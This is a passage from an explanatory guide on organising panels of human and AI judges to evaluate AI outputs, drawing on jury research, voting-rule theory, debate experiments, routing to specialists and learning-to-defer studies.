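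Kalven and Zeisel also interviewed jurors from 225 trials to reconstruct the juries' first ballots. The side with the majority on the first ballot won over 90% of the time. In Devine and colleagues' pooled figures, mostly from mock trials, a lone juror rarely persuaded the rest. Among 357 six-person juries that began with one juror against five, the lone juror won the others over in six and deadlocked the jury in 37.

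A specialist who disagrees with four novices can't count on persuading them, but may do better than a lone dissenting juror because some flaws in AI output are easy to demonstrate. A judge who runs a program and shows the others that it crashes has stronger evidence than a juror who finds a witness unconvincing.

Discussion may still be useful despite the power of the first majority, since some juries talk at length before they vote. Of the mock juries that Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington studied for their 1983 book *Inside the Jury*, 28% voted immediately and 35% discussed the case extensively first. *Jury Research in America*, an older review, reports that discussion improves a jury's collective recall of the evidence, even though most jurors keep the opinion they started with.

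A shared verdict can also hide disagreement. *A Jury of One* (Waters and Hans, 2009) analysed questionnaires from about 3,500 jurors in real criminal trials. More than a third said they would have decided against their jury's verdict if they had been deciding alone. Some may have been giving the opinion they held before the discussion, so the figure doesn't measure how many gave in to pressure. The result is still a good reason to ask judges for a private verdict after they have talked.

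### Jury size and the need to agree

*Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Jury Size* (Saks and Marti, 1997) combined 17 studies that compared juries of six and twelve, covering 2,061 juries. The larger juries were more likely to include members of minority groups, deliberated longer, deadlocked more often and possibly remembered testimony better. (Devine and colleagues' review reports the opposite finding on deadlock, apparently by mistake.) The difference in minority representation follows from the larger number of jurors. If a group makes up 10% of the population, a random jury of six includes at least one of its members 47% of the time, and a jury of twelve 72% of the time. The same probabilities apply to including a judge who knows a particular subject, if one in ten judges in the pool does.

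Devine and colleagues report that twelve jurors were no more likely than six to reach the "correct" verdict, defined as the one most of the population would prefer. That definition doesn't work for questions with factual answers, such as whether a drug dose is right.

Hastie, Penrod and Pennington showed a filmed murder trial to 69 mock juries of twelve. Some juries had to reach a unanimous verdict, while others needed only ten or eight votes. In this and similar studies, juries that didn't need unanimity finished sooner, and juries usually stopped talking once they had enough votes. Small factions also spoke less when the majority could win without them. Jurors who had to be unanimous tended to be more confident that their verdict was right, but this doesn't show that it was. An organiser who wants to hear the minority's reasons should therefore collect them before the panel knows it has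 a majority.

Discussion can weaken or strengthen a bias that jurors share. In one mock trial that Devine and colleagues describe, jurors had read damaging publicity about the defendant. Discussion almost eliminated the effect of the publicity when the prosecution's case was weak, but increased it when the case was moderately strong. Discussion might similarly stop judges who all trust fluent writing from approving an obvious error, but make them more confident in a plausible one.

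Other findings depend on the rules of criminal trials. In 12 studies, two-thirds majorities for acquittal prevailed 94% of the time, compared with 67% for two-thirds majorities for conviction. Jurors must give defendants the benefit of the doubt, but people judging a chatbot's answer have no such duty. Deadlock in court also leads to a new trial, whereas the organiser of a panel can send a disputed item to someone else. *Hung Juries*, by a member of the project that supplied Waters and Hans's data, lists ambiguous evidence among the main causes of deadlock. If a panel deadlocks, the question may need rewriting.

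### Experts in the witness box

Expert witnesses have had little effect on juries. In one experiment that Devine and colleagues describe, an expert on a car accident testified with or without a computer animation. The animation changed neither the verdicts nor the damages. In another study, 152 jurors from 36 death-penalty trials in California discussed the witnesses they had heard. Of the three kinds of witness they were asked about, professional experts were the most likely to have hurt the side that called them, often because jurors thought they would say whatever they were paid to say. The experts who helped their side explained how their general points applied to the case.

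The jurors' distrust of expert witnesses may not extend to a specialist on a panel, who works for neither side, has a vote and can answer questions. But the advice to apply general points to the specific case is useful for both. A specialist who says only "This drug is dangerous with blood thinners" gives a novice little to check. The novice can follow the argument if the specialist says "The note lists warfarin on line four, and the reply recommends ibuprofen."

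### Majority, unanimity and a single veto

"Unanimity" can mean that everyone must agree to pass an item, which gives each judge a veto, or that everyone must agree to block it. The two rules have opposite effects. Suppose one specialist and four novices vote independently. Each judge passes 90% of sound items and notices 60% of ordinary flaws. The specialist also notices 90% of technical flaws, while the novices flag items with technical flaws no more often than sound ones.

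| What it takes to block an item | Sound items blocked | Ordinary flaws caught | Technical flaws caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag (unanimity to pass) | 41% | 99% | 93% |
| Two flags | 8% | 91% | 31% |
| Three flags (majority) | 1% | 68% | 5% |
| Five flags (unanimity to block) | 0.001% | 8% | 0.01% |
| The specialist's flag, or any three | 10% | 79% | 90% |

Letting any one of five judges veto an item catches almost every flaw but blocks 41% of sound items (1 − 0.9⁵). Requiring a majority to block an item stops hardly any sound ones, but misses 95% of the flaws that only the specialist can see. If the organiser knows who the specialist is, giving only that person a veto is a reasonable compromise. Otherwise, a single flag can trigger a second review instead of a block, so a false alarm takes a few minutes to check and a good answer isn't lost.

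The panel also has to decide whether to vote on the reply as a whole or on each requirement separately. Suppose a reply must be both accurate and safe. Judge A thinks it is both, B thinks it is accurate but unsafe, and C thinks it is safe but inaccurate. If they vote on the reply as a whole, B and C reject it. If they vote on each requirement separately, both requirements are met by two votes to one, and the reply passes. In a mock civil trial with two legal tests, Kameda (1991) found that verdicts depended on whether jurors worked through the tests together or began with their own conclusions. The organiser should therefore choose one method in advance and use it for every item.

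### Why judges might not use a veto

The table assumes that judges report what they see. In 1998, the political scientists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that a unanimity rule gives people a reason not to report what they see. They argued that juries that must be unanimous to convict can therefore convict more innocent people than juries that vote by majority. The same reasoning applies to a panel that must be unanimous to pass an item.

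Suppose half of the items are flawed, five judges are each right 80% of the time, one vote is enough to block an item, and passing a flawed item is as bad as blocking a sound one. A judge who thinks an item is flawed can change the result only if the other four pass it. If those four voted honestly, the odds that the item is sound are 4⁴, or 256, to 1 based on their votes. The judge's own impression lowers those odds only to 64 to 1, so the judge should pass the item too.

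If everyone reasoned like this, nobody would flag anything, and a pass would carry no information. The stable outcome lies in between. Let σ be the chance that a judge passes an item despite thinking it flawed. Judges have no reason to change their behaviour when the evidence from four passes exactly balances their own impression:

[(0.8 + 0.2σ) / (0.2 + 0.8σ)]⁴ = 4.

This gives a σ of about 0.56. The panel then passes 11% of flawed items and blocks 37% of sound ones. If the judges voted honestly under majority rule, they would get 6% of each kind wrong. If all five used the veto honestly, they would pass 0.03% of flawed items but block 67% of sound ones.

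Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the theory in the laboratory in 2000, using groups of three or six people, with coloured balls as evidence. Under unanimity, many people voted for the equivalent of conviction against their own evidence, roughly as the theory predicts. But the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, because one honest vote to acquit was enough to prevent a conviction. In a 2011 experiment by Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv, letting people talk before voting shrank the differences between voting rules and improved the groups' decisions.

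The effect on individual votes is therefore real, but the harm to the panel's verdict is less certain. An organiser can weaken the incentive by paying judges for their own accuracy rather than the panel's, and by asking them what they see in the item rather than whether to block it.

### When two heads are better than one

A 2010 study by Bahador Bahrami and colleagues provides some of the clearest evidence that discussion can help. Two people watched the same brief displays and separately said which one contained a faint target. If they disagreed, they talked until they had a joint answer. Pairs whose members were about equally good at spotting the target outperformed their better member. When the experimenters degraded one person's display, the pair did worse than the better member alone.

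The results fit a model in which people share how confident they are and treat both reports as equally meaningful. If s₁ and s₂ measure how sensitive each person is to the target, the pair's sensitivity is

s_pair = (s₁ + s₂) / √2.

The pair beats its better member only if the weaker member's sensitivity is more than about 41% (√2 − 1) of the stronger member's. If items are equally difficult and the two judges' errors are independent, a specialist who is right 90% of the time gains from a partner only if the partner is right more than about 70% of the time. The pair is right 93% of the time with an 80% partner, but only 86% of the time with a 60% partner. If the specialist and the 60% partner knew how accurate each of them was and weighted their evidence accordingly, they would be right slightly more than 90% of the time.

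Sharing confidence may matter more than conversation here. Koriat's pairs, described earlier, also beat their better member, even though they never met. Organisers can collect confidence ratings on a form, but relying on them fails on questions where most people are confidently wrong.

Joaquín Navajas and colleagues found a larger benefit with numerical estimates. In their 2018 study, 5,180 people at a live event answered questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer to each. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of people's initial answers. AISI cites this study when it asks whether raters should talk before they judge AI outputs.

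The groups did not talk to each other, so a mistake in one group could not spread to the rest. An organiser with 15 judges could copy this by forming three groups of five and combining the groups' answers. As with select crowds, the gain may be smaller for pass-or-fail verdicts.

### Conformity and rank

In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people compared the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. About a third of their answers followed the actors, though people hardly ever made mistakes when they answered alone. The effect was much smaller when one other person in the group gave the right answer.

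Judges can copy one another for sensible reasons too. Suppose nine judges, each right 80% of the time, vote aloud in turn. If the first two both pass an item, the third has good reason to pass it even after noticing a possible flaw, since two opinions outweigh one. Every later judge is in the same position, so the remaining votes add no information. The same thing happens whenever one side gets two votes ahead. The panel will be right about 94% of the time, compared with 98% if everyone voted secretly. Studies of juries confirm that voting order can change individual jurors' minds.

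Rank adds to the problem. E. Paul Torrance gave puzzles to bomber crews in 1954 and found that they accepted a right answer most readily from the pilot and least readily from the gunner. A senior doctor on a panel may likewise sway a nurse who noticed something the doctor missed.

Groups also tend to talk about what everyone already knows. In a 1985 experiment, Garold Stasser and William Titus gave groups information about candidates for a student office. When each member had a different part of the information favoring the best candidate, the groups often failed to combine it and chose someone else. Similarly, a panel might discuss a reply's tone at length while the one judge who knows that a tax rule has changed never mentions it.

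Having everyone submit written, unsigned reasons at the same time reduces these pressures, but novices then can't tell which reason came from the specialist. The organiser can make up for this by giving the specialist's final vote more weight, based on how well they do on gold questions, instead of relying on them to dominate the discussion.

### Debate, voting and discussion with 507 people

Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested many of these choices on the oversight of AI. They used 100 pairs of claims about ten subjects, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and "mirror" molecules. Each of the 507 participants considered only one subject. They first said which of two general statements about it they believed, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that they don't. They then chose between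 two specific claims, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research into them. About half of the participants began with the correct general belief.

Most participants then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Others questioned a single consultant that argued for an assigned answer. Some of those who read a debate then talked online, either with other participants for three to ten minutes or with two AI models that argued for opposite sides.

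| Procedure | Who was scored | At the start | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a question on a related claim | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
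| Majority vote of three | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Confidence-weighted vote of three | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

Among single judges, debate moved 19 people from the wrong answer to the right one and four the other way. Consultancy moved 16 towards the right answer and 18 away from it, but raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100. The rises for the 92 single judges and for both kinds of voting were too large to attribute to chance, but those for the other procedures were not.

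The evidence for debate is weaker than the 16-point rise suggests. The judges who read debates started well below 50%, and their final score of 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points, so they may have done no better than guessing. Their final nine-point lead over the consultancy group could also be due to chance. The strongest evidence for debate is that these judges corrected 19 wrong answers and made four new errors.

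Carro and colleagues formed the voting panels afterwards, by putting people who had read the same debate into groups of three and scoring the majority of their separate verdicts. Majority voting was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Both figures come from the same groups using the same rule, so the rise measures the effect of the debate, not of voting. Comparing the groups with individuals who had also read a debate is a better test of voting. In the pooled debate and discussion experiments, 61.3% of individuals were right after the debate, so majority voting added about one point, far less than the 11-point margin of error for 72 groups.

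The evidence for weighting votes by confidence is just as weak. After the debate, the weighted vote was right in 47 groups and the plain majority in 45. The weighted vote had the same two-group lead before the debate, 33 to 31, so the debate improved both by 14 groups. Confidence was still somewhat informative, since 74% of people who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right.

Discussion between people changed few minds. Afterwards, six of the 127 participants had switched to the right answer and seven to the wrong one, but average confidence had risen from 66 to 71. An organiser who judged the discussion by participants' confidence would wrongly conclude that it had helped.

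The groups' starting beliefs mattered more than the method of combining votes. Groups in which most members began with the correct general belief were right 83% of the time after the debate. Groups in which most began with the wrong one were right only 42% of the time, even though the debate had more than doubled their score. The panels mixed people with different beliefs, but all the participants were novices, so the results don't show what happens when a panel mixes specialists with novices. The researchers wrote the claims themselves and did not have specialists verify them.

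### Panels of AI judges that talk

Carro and colleagues ran similar tests on AI judges. They told each judge to hold either a correct or an incorrect general belief, and built panels of three or seven judges with a one-judge majority for one belief or the other. In most panels, every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4. The diverse panels drew on five models, and each judge had an invented personal background.

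When panels of three identical models had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The scoring may explain much of this drop. Before the discussion, the researchers scored each panel's majority verdict, so every panel had an answer. Afterwards, they counted the roughly 4% of panels that failed to agree as wrong. The five-point drop amounts to about 19 panels, and up to 16 of those may have deadlocked rather than agreed on a wrong answer. An organiser who sends deadlocked items to a specialist would lose less accuracy.

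Pressure to agree clearly affected individual judges, though. In panels of three that did not have to agree, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time and judges in the majority 8%. In panels that had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%. In identical panels without a consensus rule, minority judges who were right gave in somewhat more often than those who were wrong, so giving in did not indicate that a judge had been wrong.

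Discussion helped only the diverse panels. It raised the accuracy of judges on diverse panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. On panels of seven identical judges, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. But the diverse judges had been right 61.3% of the time before the debate, so the debate lowered their accuracy, and debate and discussion together raised it by only three percentage points. The researchers changed the models and the invented backgrounds together, so the results don't show which of the two helped. They also didn't test voting on diverse panels, and a vote might have done as well without any discussion.

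Larger panels did not reliably score higher. With majority voting, three identical judges scored 53.8% and seven scored 56.3%. These judges were told to hold their beliefs but also to revise them for good reasons, so some of their stubbornness may reflect how they followed those instructions. People who sincerely hold a mistaken belief could behave differently.

### A procedure that keeps both sets of votes

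An organiser who doesn't yet know whether separate votes or discussion works better can try both. In the following procedure, judges vote separately before they talk, so the organiser can check whether talking improved their votes.

1. Each judge gives a private verdict. Nobody sees another judge's answer, and the organiser stores the verdict permanently.
2. Each judge states a confidence from 50% to 100%, and writes a sentence or two of reasons that point to something in the item.
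3. The judges exchange reasons, without names or vote counts. Everyone reads every reason before replying. If the panel talks aloud, a moderator starts with the reason that fewest people gave, and the most senior person speaks last.
4. Each judge gives a second private verdict and confidence. The panel doesn't have to agree, and a judge who changes answer says which reason was responsible.
5. The organiser combines the second verdicts using a rule fixed in advance, with weights from gold questions where possible. If a judge has pointed to a serious flaw that nobody has answered, the item gets another check, whatever the vote.

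Discussion takes much more of the judges' time than voting separately. If five judges each spend three minutes on an item, their verdicts take 15 minutes of paid time. A ten-minute discussion adds another 50, for a total of 65. If the panel discusses only the items it disagrees on, and those are one in five, the average falls to 25 minutes per item. The organiser should also have the panel discuss a few unanimous items, since the judges may all have made the same mistake.

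Comparing the first and second verdicts on gold questions shows whether the discussion is worth paying for. Only the verdicts that changed matter. If 30 changed, at least 21 would need to have moved towards the right answer for chance to be an unlikely explanation. More would be needed if the changes came from a few panels whose members persuaded one another. If the changes go both ways about equally, as they did among Carro's participants, the organiser can drop the discussion and use the first verdicts.

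## Sending each item to the right judge

Routing means deciding who judges each item. A panel that discusses only the items it disagrees on is already doing this. Most items in a typical batch don't need a specialist, so routing can save much of the specialists' time. The difficulty is finding the items that do need one without having a specialist read everything.

### Deciding where an item goes

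The simplest method is to assign items by subject. Suppose a chatbot answers questions in five subjects, and each has a specialist who is right 90% of the time in that subject and 60% of the time in the others. If all five specialists vote on every item, each item gets one vote at 90% accuracy and four at 60%, so the majority is right 78.6% of the time, as in the earlier panel. Sending each item only to its own specialist raises accuracy to 90% and takes a fifth as many votes. If one item in ten goes to the wrong specialist, accuracy falls to 87%.

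Routing by difficulty is harder because the organiser has to predict difficulty before anyone has judged the item. Length, topic and past splits on similar items are rough guides. Disagreement between two cheap verdicts is a more direct sign, but checking for it requires twice as many of them and misses any mistake that both judges make. A judge's or a model's confidence costs almost nothing to collect, but it doesn't flag confident errors.

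### Two novices and a specialist

A two-stage review of 1,000 answers, 50 of them flawed, shows what routing can save. Two novices each read every answer for $2 a verdict, with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.9. Any answer that either one flags goes to a specialist, who charges $50 and has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The prices are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that all three judges err independently.

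1. Both novices miss a quarter of the flaws, so at least one of them flags 37.5 of the 50 flawed answers.
2. Both novices pass 81% of the sound answers, so at least one of them flags 180.5 of the 950.
3. The specialist therefore reads 218 answers and finds 0.9 × 37.5, or about 34, of the flaws.
4. The cost is 2,000 × $2 + 218 × $50, or $14,900.

| Procedure | Answers the specialist reads | Flaws found | Sound answers blocked | Cost |
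|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist reads everything | 1,000 | 45 | 190 | $50,000 |
| Either novice's alarm goes to the specialist | 218 | 33.8 | 36 | $14,900 |
| The same, but both novices miss the same flaws | 206 | 22.5 | 36 | $14,275 |
| One novice's alarms go to the specialist | 120 | 22.5 | 19 | $8,000 |
| Specialist settles only the novices' disagreements | 196 | 35 | 44 | $13,800 |

The two-stage review finds three-quarters as many flaws as the specialist alone, for 30% of the cost. Having the specialist read everything would find 11 more flaws, at about $3,100 each. That price may be worth paying to check advice about drug doses but too high for restaurant tips.

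If both novices miss the same 25 flaws, the specialist finds only 22.5, and the cost hardly changes because most of it goes to checking false alarms. The second novice adds $6,275 to the cost and finds nothing that the first one didn't. Even a moderate correlation of 0.3 between the novices' misses lowers the number of flaws the specialist finds from 34 to about 30.

Under the rule in the last row, the organiser blocks any answer that both novices flag, and the specialist reads only the answers on which the novices disagree. This finds slightly more flaws and costs $1,100 less, but it blocks about eight more sound answers.

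### Checking answers that nobody flagged

When every answer that either novice flags goes to the specialist, the specialist never sees the rest. If the novices err independently, 782 answers go unflagged, and 12 or 13 of them (1.6%) are flawed. If they miss the same flaws, 794 go unflagged, and 25 of them (3.1%) are flawed.

The organiser can't tell from the flagged answers which of these is true. A method borrowed from counting wild animals estimates the total number of flaws by multiplying the numbers of confirmed flaws that each novice flagged, then dividing by the number that both flagged. If the novices are independent, each flagged 22.5 of the confirmed flaws and both flagged 11.25, so the estimate is 22.5²/11.25, or 45. The organiser has found about 34 and correctly concludes that the novices missed a quarter. If the novices miss the same flaws, both flagged the same 22.5, so the estimate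 is 22.5²/22.5, or 22.5, and the organiser concludes that they missed nothing when they missed half.

A random check of unflagged answers avoids this problem. Having the specialist read 50 from each batch adds $2,500. This specialist wrongly flags one sound answer in five, or about ten in the sample, so the organiser has to check each flag against a reliable reference before counting it. Each real flaw in the sample represents about 16 among the unflagged answers, so finding two would suggest that about 31 flaws went unflagged.

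Even if 100 checks find no flaws, the flaw rate could still be as high as 3%. The organiser would need roughly 640 checks, or 13 batches, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate is 3.1% rather than 1.6%. It therefore makes sense to check some unflagged answers in every batch and add up the results.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar problem in software that learns, as it runs, when to trust a language model. The software finds out whether the model was right only when it sends a question to a specialist, so once it decides to trust the model on some type of question, it stops getting evidence that could change that decision. Suppose the model is right on 60% of such questions, and the organiser stops checking them and trusts the model from then on if its first three answers are right. There is a 22% chance of this happening.

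Their remedy is to assume that the model is as inaccurate as the evidence plausibly allows. After three right answers out of three, a cautious estimate of its accuracy (a 95% lower bound) is only 37%. If the organiser wants at least 75% accuracy, the model has to get 11 right in a row before the checks stop. But stopping the checks is safe only if the model and the questions stay the same, as their theory assumes. Random checks can also catch later changes.

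### Asking specialists only about their own field

A random check still needs someone who can recognise a right answer, and some problems span so many fields that nobody can. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, ask each specialist only to rule out answers in their own field. For example, a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to tell that the illness isn't heart disease.

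The method uses multiple-choice questions in which each of the K options belongs to a different specialist's field. For each question, the organiser picks a specialist at random and asks whether the option in their field is correct. If the specialist says yes, the organiser has the answer, and if not, the organiser can rule out that option.

Let A be the model's accuracy, and let q be the share of questions with a ruled-out option on which the model avoided that option. When the model is right, it always avoids the ruled-out option. When it is wrong, it has chosen the ruled-out option with probability 1/(K − 1), because the random choice of specialist makes every wrong option equally likely to be the one ruled out. So 1 − q = (1 − A)/(K − 1), which gives

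A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options and a q of 0.9, the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

A "no" carries less information than a full answer. With K options and a model whose accuracy is A, it takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many "no" answers to match the precision of a set of full answers. That is about 3.9 times as many in this example, and 71 times as many with 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time.

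Using the yeses as well as the noes recovers some of the lost precision. If 1,000 questions each go to one of four specialists, about 250 will get a yes and 750 a no. Yin and colleagues estimate the model's accuracy separately from each group, then average the two estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the combined estimate has a margin of error of about 4.3 percentage points, about what 440 full answers would give.

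Yin and colleagues used known answers in place of specialists in their experiments. On MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, GPT-5-nano's accuracy over the full set was 77.97%. Three runs with 300 noes each estimated it at 77.0% on average, but the estimates had a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Combining 300 full answers with nine times as many noes gave an estimate of 77.97%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Across five comparisons, the combined estimates were off by an average of 1.4 points, compared with 1.9 for the full answers alone. The method was least precise on a set of financial reports from 16 industries, as the formula predicts when there are many options and accuracy is low.

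Yin and colleagues also used the "no" answers to guide two programs that search for better ways of prompting a model. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. They tried maximising both q and the corrected accuracy, and reported whichever did better, which makes the result look somewhat better than it is. Because the correction is linear, it can't change which system scores highest on the same answers, so some of the difference between the results from the two scores was probably due to luck in the search.

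### When specialists wrongly rule out an answer

The simulated specialists never ruled out the right answer, but real people sometimes do. *CLImage* (2023) asked online workers to name a category that a picture did not show. They chose the true label by mistake 3.93% of the time on a set with 10 categories and 2.80% on one with 20. Choosing at random would have given error rates of 10% and 5%.

If a share ε of the noes rule out the right answer, the formula's estimate falls by

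(K − 1) × ε × (q + A − 1).

With four options and an ε of 3.93%, a model that is right 70% of the time appears to be 63% accurate, and one that is right 95% of the time appears to be 84% accurate. Measured accuracy falls more for better models because they more often choose the right option when a specialist has wrongly ruled it out.

Specialists may be better at this than online workers labelling pictures, but their task is harder. In *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (2026), each worker saw four randomly chosen labels and picked one that didn't fit, so they could reject whichever looked most obviously wrong. A specialist has to rule on a single field, however close the case. If specialists fail to recognise one in ten of the cases in their own field, about 3.2% of their "no" answers are wrong when there are four options, close to the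 error rate in the example.

Wrong yeses can do even more damage, because three-quarters of the questions a specialist sees in this example belong to someone else. If the same specialists also wrongly claim 5% of those questions, about 14% of all yeses are wrong. The organiser can measure both kinds of mistake with gold questions and correct for them. Yin and colleagues suggest using existing methods for noisy or biased rejections.

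Letting specialists choose which option to reject would inflate the model's estimated accuracy, because they would tend to reject absurd options that the model also avoids. If the model never chose a rejected option, q and the estimated accuracy would both be 100%, however often the model was wrong. The organiser therefore has to choose the field at random.

### Learning which specialist to ask

An organiser writes the routing rules described so far by hand. In learning to defer, software learns from past verdicts whether a model should handle an item itself or pass it to a specialist, and which specialist to choose. If accuracy is all that matters, the best rule gives each item to the model or specialist most likely to get it right. If the model has an 80% chance of handling a tax question correctly, one specialist an 85% chance and another 70%, the question goes to the first specialist.

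Those chances are hard to estimate for an item that nobody has judged. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues explain in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) that the usual training methods need every specialist's verdict on every training item. With nine specialists, 5,000 items and $50 a verdict, that would cost $2.25 million. Their method picks one specialist at random for each item, then decides, partly at random, whether to ask for a verdict. It is more likely to ask when the routing rules still under consideration disagree about that specialist. In their tests, it matched the accuracy of the usual approach with less than 40% of the verdicts. The training items still need known answers, though, so the method saves only on verdicts.

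*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs only one specialist's verdict per item. It trains a single model to predict whether a given specialist would be right about a given item. A second program then assigns a whole batch at once to minimize the expected cost of errors without exceeding anyone's workload. In tests on fraud alerts with nine simulated analysts, the method cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The paper also advises against training the main model only on the items it will decide itself, because it would then do badly on the others when specialists were away.

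*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) offers a simpler option that needs no training. The model lists the answers it considers plausible, and the item goes to the specialist with the best record of telling those answers apart. If the model can't decide between pneumonia and heart failure, a doctor's record on skin diseases is irrelevant. But a doctor with 200 gold cases may have only ten that involve those two conditions, too few for a reliable comparison. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) tries to supplement such short records with artificial verdicts generated from a handful of each specialist's real ones. So far it has worked with ten simulated specialists.

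Adding a specialist should never make an ideal router worse, since the router can ignore the newcomer. But Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, found that standard training methods often get worse as the number of specialists grows. These methods treat "ask specialist 1", "ask specialist 2" and so on as extra answers alongside the real ones. During training, each real answer's probability is in effect divided by

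1 + the sum of the specialists' accuracies.

Suppose the right answer has a probability of 80% and its nearest rival 10%. With one specialist who is right 80% of the time, both probabilities are divided by 1.8, which shrinks the gap between them from 70 percentage points to 39. With ten such specialists, the probabilities are divided by 9 and the gap shrinks to 8 points, so it is harder for the model to learn which answer is right.

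For each training item, Liu, Cao and colleagues instead count only the specialist the router currently rates highest among those who got it right. The divisor then never exceeds 2, however many specialists there are. The table shows the share of wrong final answers with one common version of the training method.

| Images and specialists | Number of specialists | Standard method | Revised method |
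|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, simulated dog specialists | 4 | 42.7% | 42.1% |
| | 20 | 48.0% | 41.3% |
| MiceBone, real people | 2 | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| | 8 | 16.7% | 13.4% |
| Chaoyang, real people | 2 | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| | 8 | 3.4% | 2.0% |

On the Chaoyang images, the revised method still did slightly worse with more people, though another version of it improved. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

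Researchers have studied learning to defer for longer with one specialist than with several. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits a 2023 paper by Verma and colleagues with first extending the common one-specialist training methods to several. Many tests still simulate the specialists. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) uses labels from 2,571 online workers, but they were labelling simple pictures. It is still unknown whether these methods can route a legal memo or a long program to the right person. An organiser with a few specialists and a few hundred past verdicts should probably start with a table of each person's accuracy by subject.

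### Dividing work between people and an AI judge

Even if an AI judge is more accurate than people overall, it may still help to send people the items it is unsure about. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from the chatbot Gemini's replies. The task was to judge whether each sentence was factually accurate, which trained fact-checkers had already determined.

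The AI judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to search the web and assess each claim in a sentence. It rated every sentence 50 times. Jain and colleagues discarded badly formatted ratings, then took the majority of the rest as the AI's verdict and the share that agreed as its confidence. When its confidence was 62% or lower, which happened for 280 sentences, they instead used the majority verdict of several novices recruited online.

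| Who gave the verdict | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 low-confidence sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Novices' majority | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI judge | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| AI judge when confident, otherwise novices | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| AI judge when confident, otherwise novices with evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

Dividing the work helped because the AI judge's accuracy fell more than the novices' on sentences where its confidence was low. The novices were about 11 points more accurate than the AI judge on 15% of the sentences, which accounts for the overall gain of 1.6 points.

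People never checked most of the AI judge's errors. It was wrong about roughly 236 sentences, but only about 111 of those were among the 280 sent to people. The other 125 were among the 1,638 sentences on which it was confident, so about 8% of the verdicts that nobody checked were wrong. Even perfect human judges on the 280 sentences would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%.

### What assistance added

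Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of showing novices the AI judge's work on the low-confidence sentences, with a separate group for each and another group working unaided. Showing search results and selected quotations, but not the AI judge's reasoning or verdict, raised an individual novice's accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3% (p = 0.023). None of the other eight clearly improved it. But with nine tests, there is about a 19% chance of at least one p-value this low even if none of the nine worked.

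The effect of this help depended on whether the AI judge was right. Quotations raised novices' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI judge was right, and made no clear difference when it was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%). Also showing novices the judge's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to 86% when the judge was right, but lowered it when the judge was wrong. Earlier experiments found the same over-deference. It is especially risky on low-confidence items, because the AI judge is wrong on about two in five of them.

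The 91.3% in the table probably overstates the benefit of assistance. Jain and colleagues collected the assisted ratings after the unaided ones and let earlier participants return, so some of the gain may have come from practice. In a later round, unaided novices' average accuracy on all the sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. Dividing the work in that round gave 90.3% accuracy without assistance and 90.5% with quotations. Showing novices everything, including the AI judge's confidence, now lowered their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

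### Resetting the threshold

A confidence threshold is useful only for the model and the people it was set for. If a new AI judge were right on 80% of its low-confidence sentences and the novices were still right on 71.3%, sending the novices the same 280 sentences would lower overall accuracy by about 1.3 points. A new model may also be overconfident. If it reported 90% confidence on sentences it gets right 60% of the time, a threshold of 62% would send none of them to people. Gemini 1.5 Pro is well behind current models, so the 62% figure is of little use today.

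An organiser who changes the model therefore has to compare it with people again at each level of confidence. Telling 60.5% from 71.3% takes about 300 low-confidence items, according to the formula for comparing two judges. If 15% of items are low-confidence, the organiser needs about 2,000 gold questions to get that many. Saving the items verified in random checks, which accumulate over time, and running each new model on them takes less work. But the saved set has to include items from both sides of the threshold, weighted by how common they are in ordinary work.

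The organiser should choose the threshold on one part of the set and measure its accuracy on another. Jain and colleagues used the same sentences for both, which they acknowledge as a key limitation. Their main result doesn't depend on the exact threshold, since a range of them beat the AI judge alone. People's accuracy changes too, so the organiser should repeat the comparison after judges have had time to practise, even if the model stays the same.

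### Confident errors

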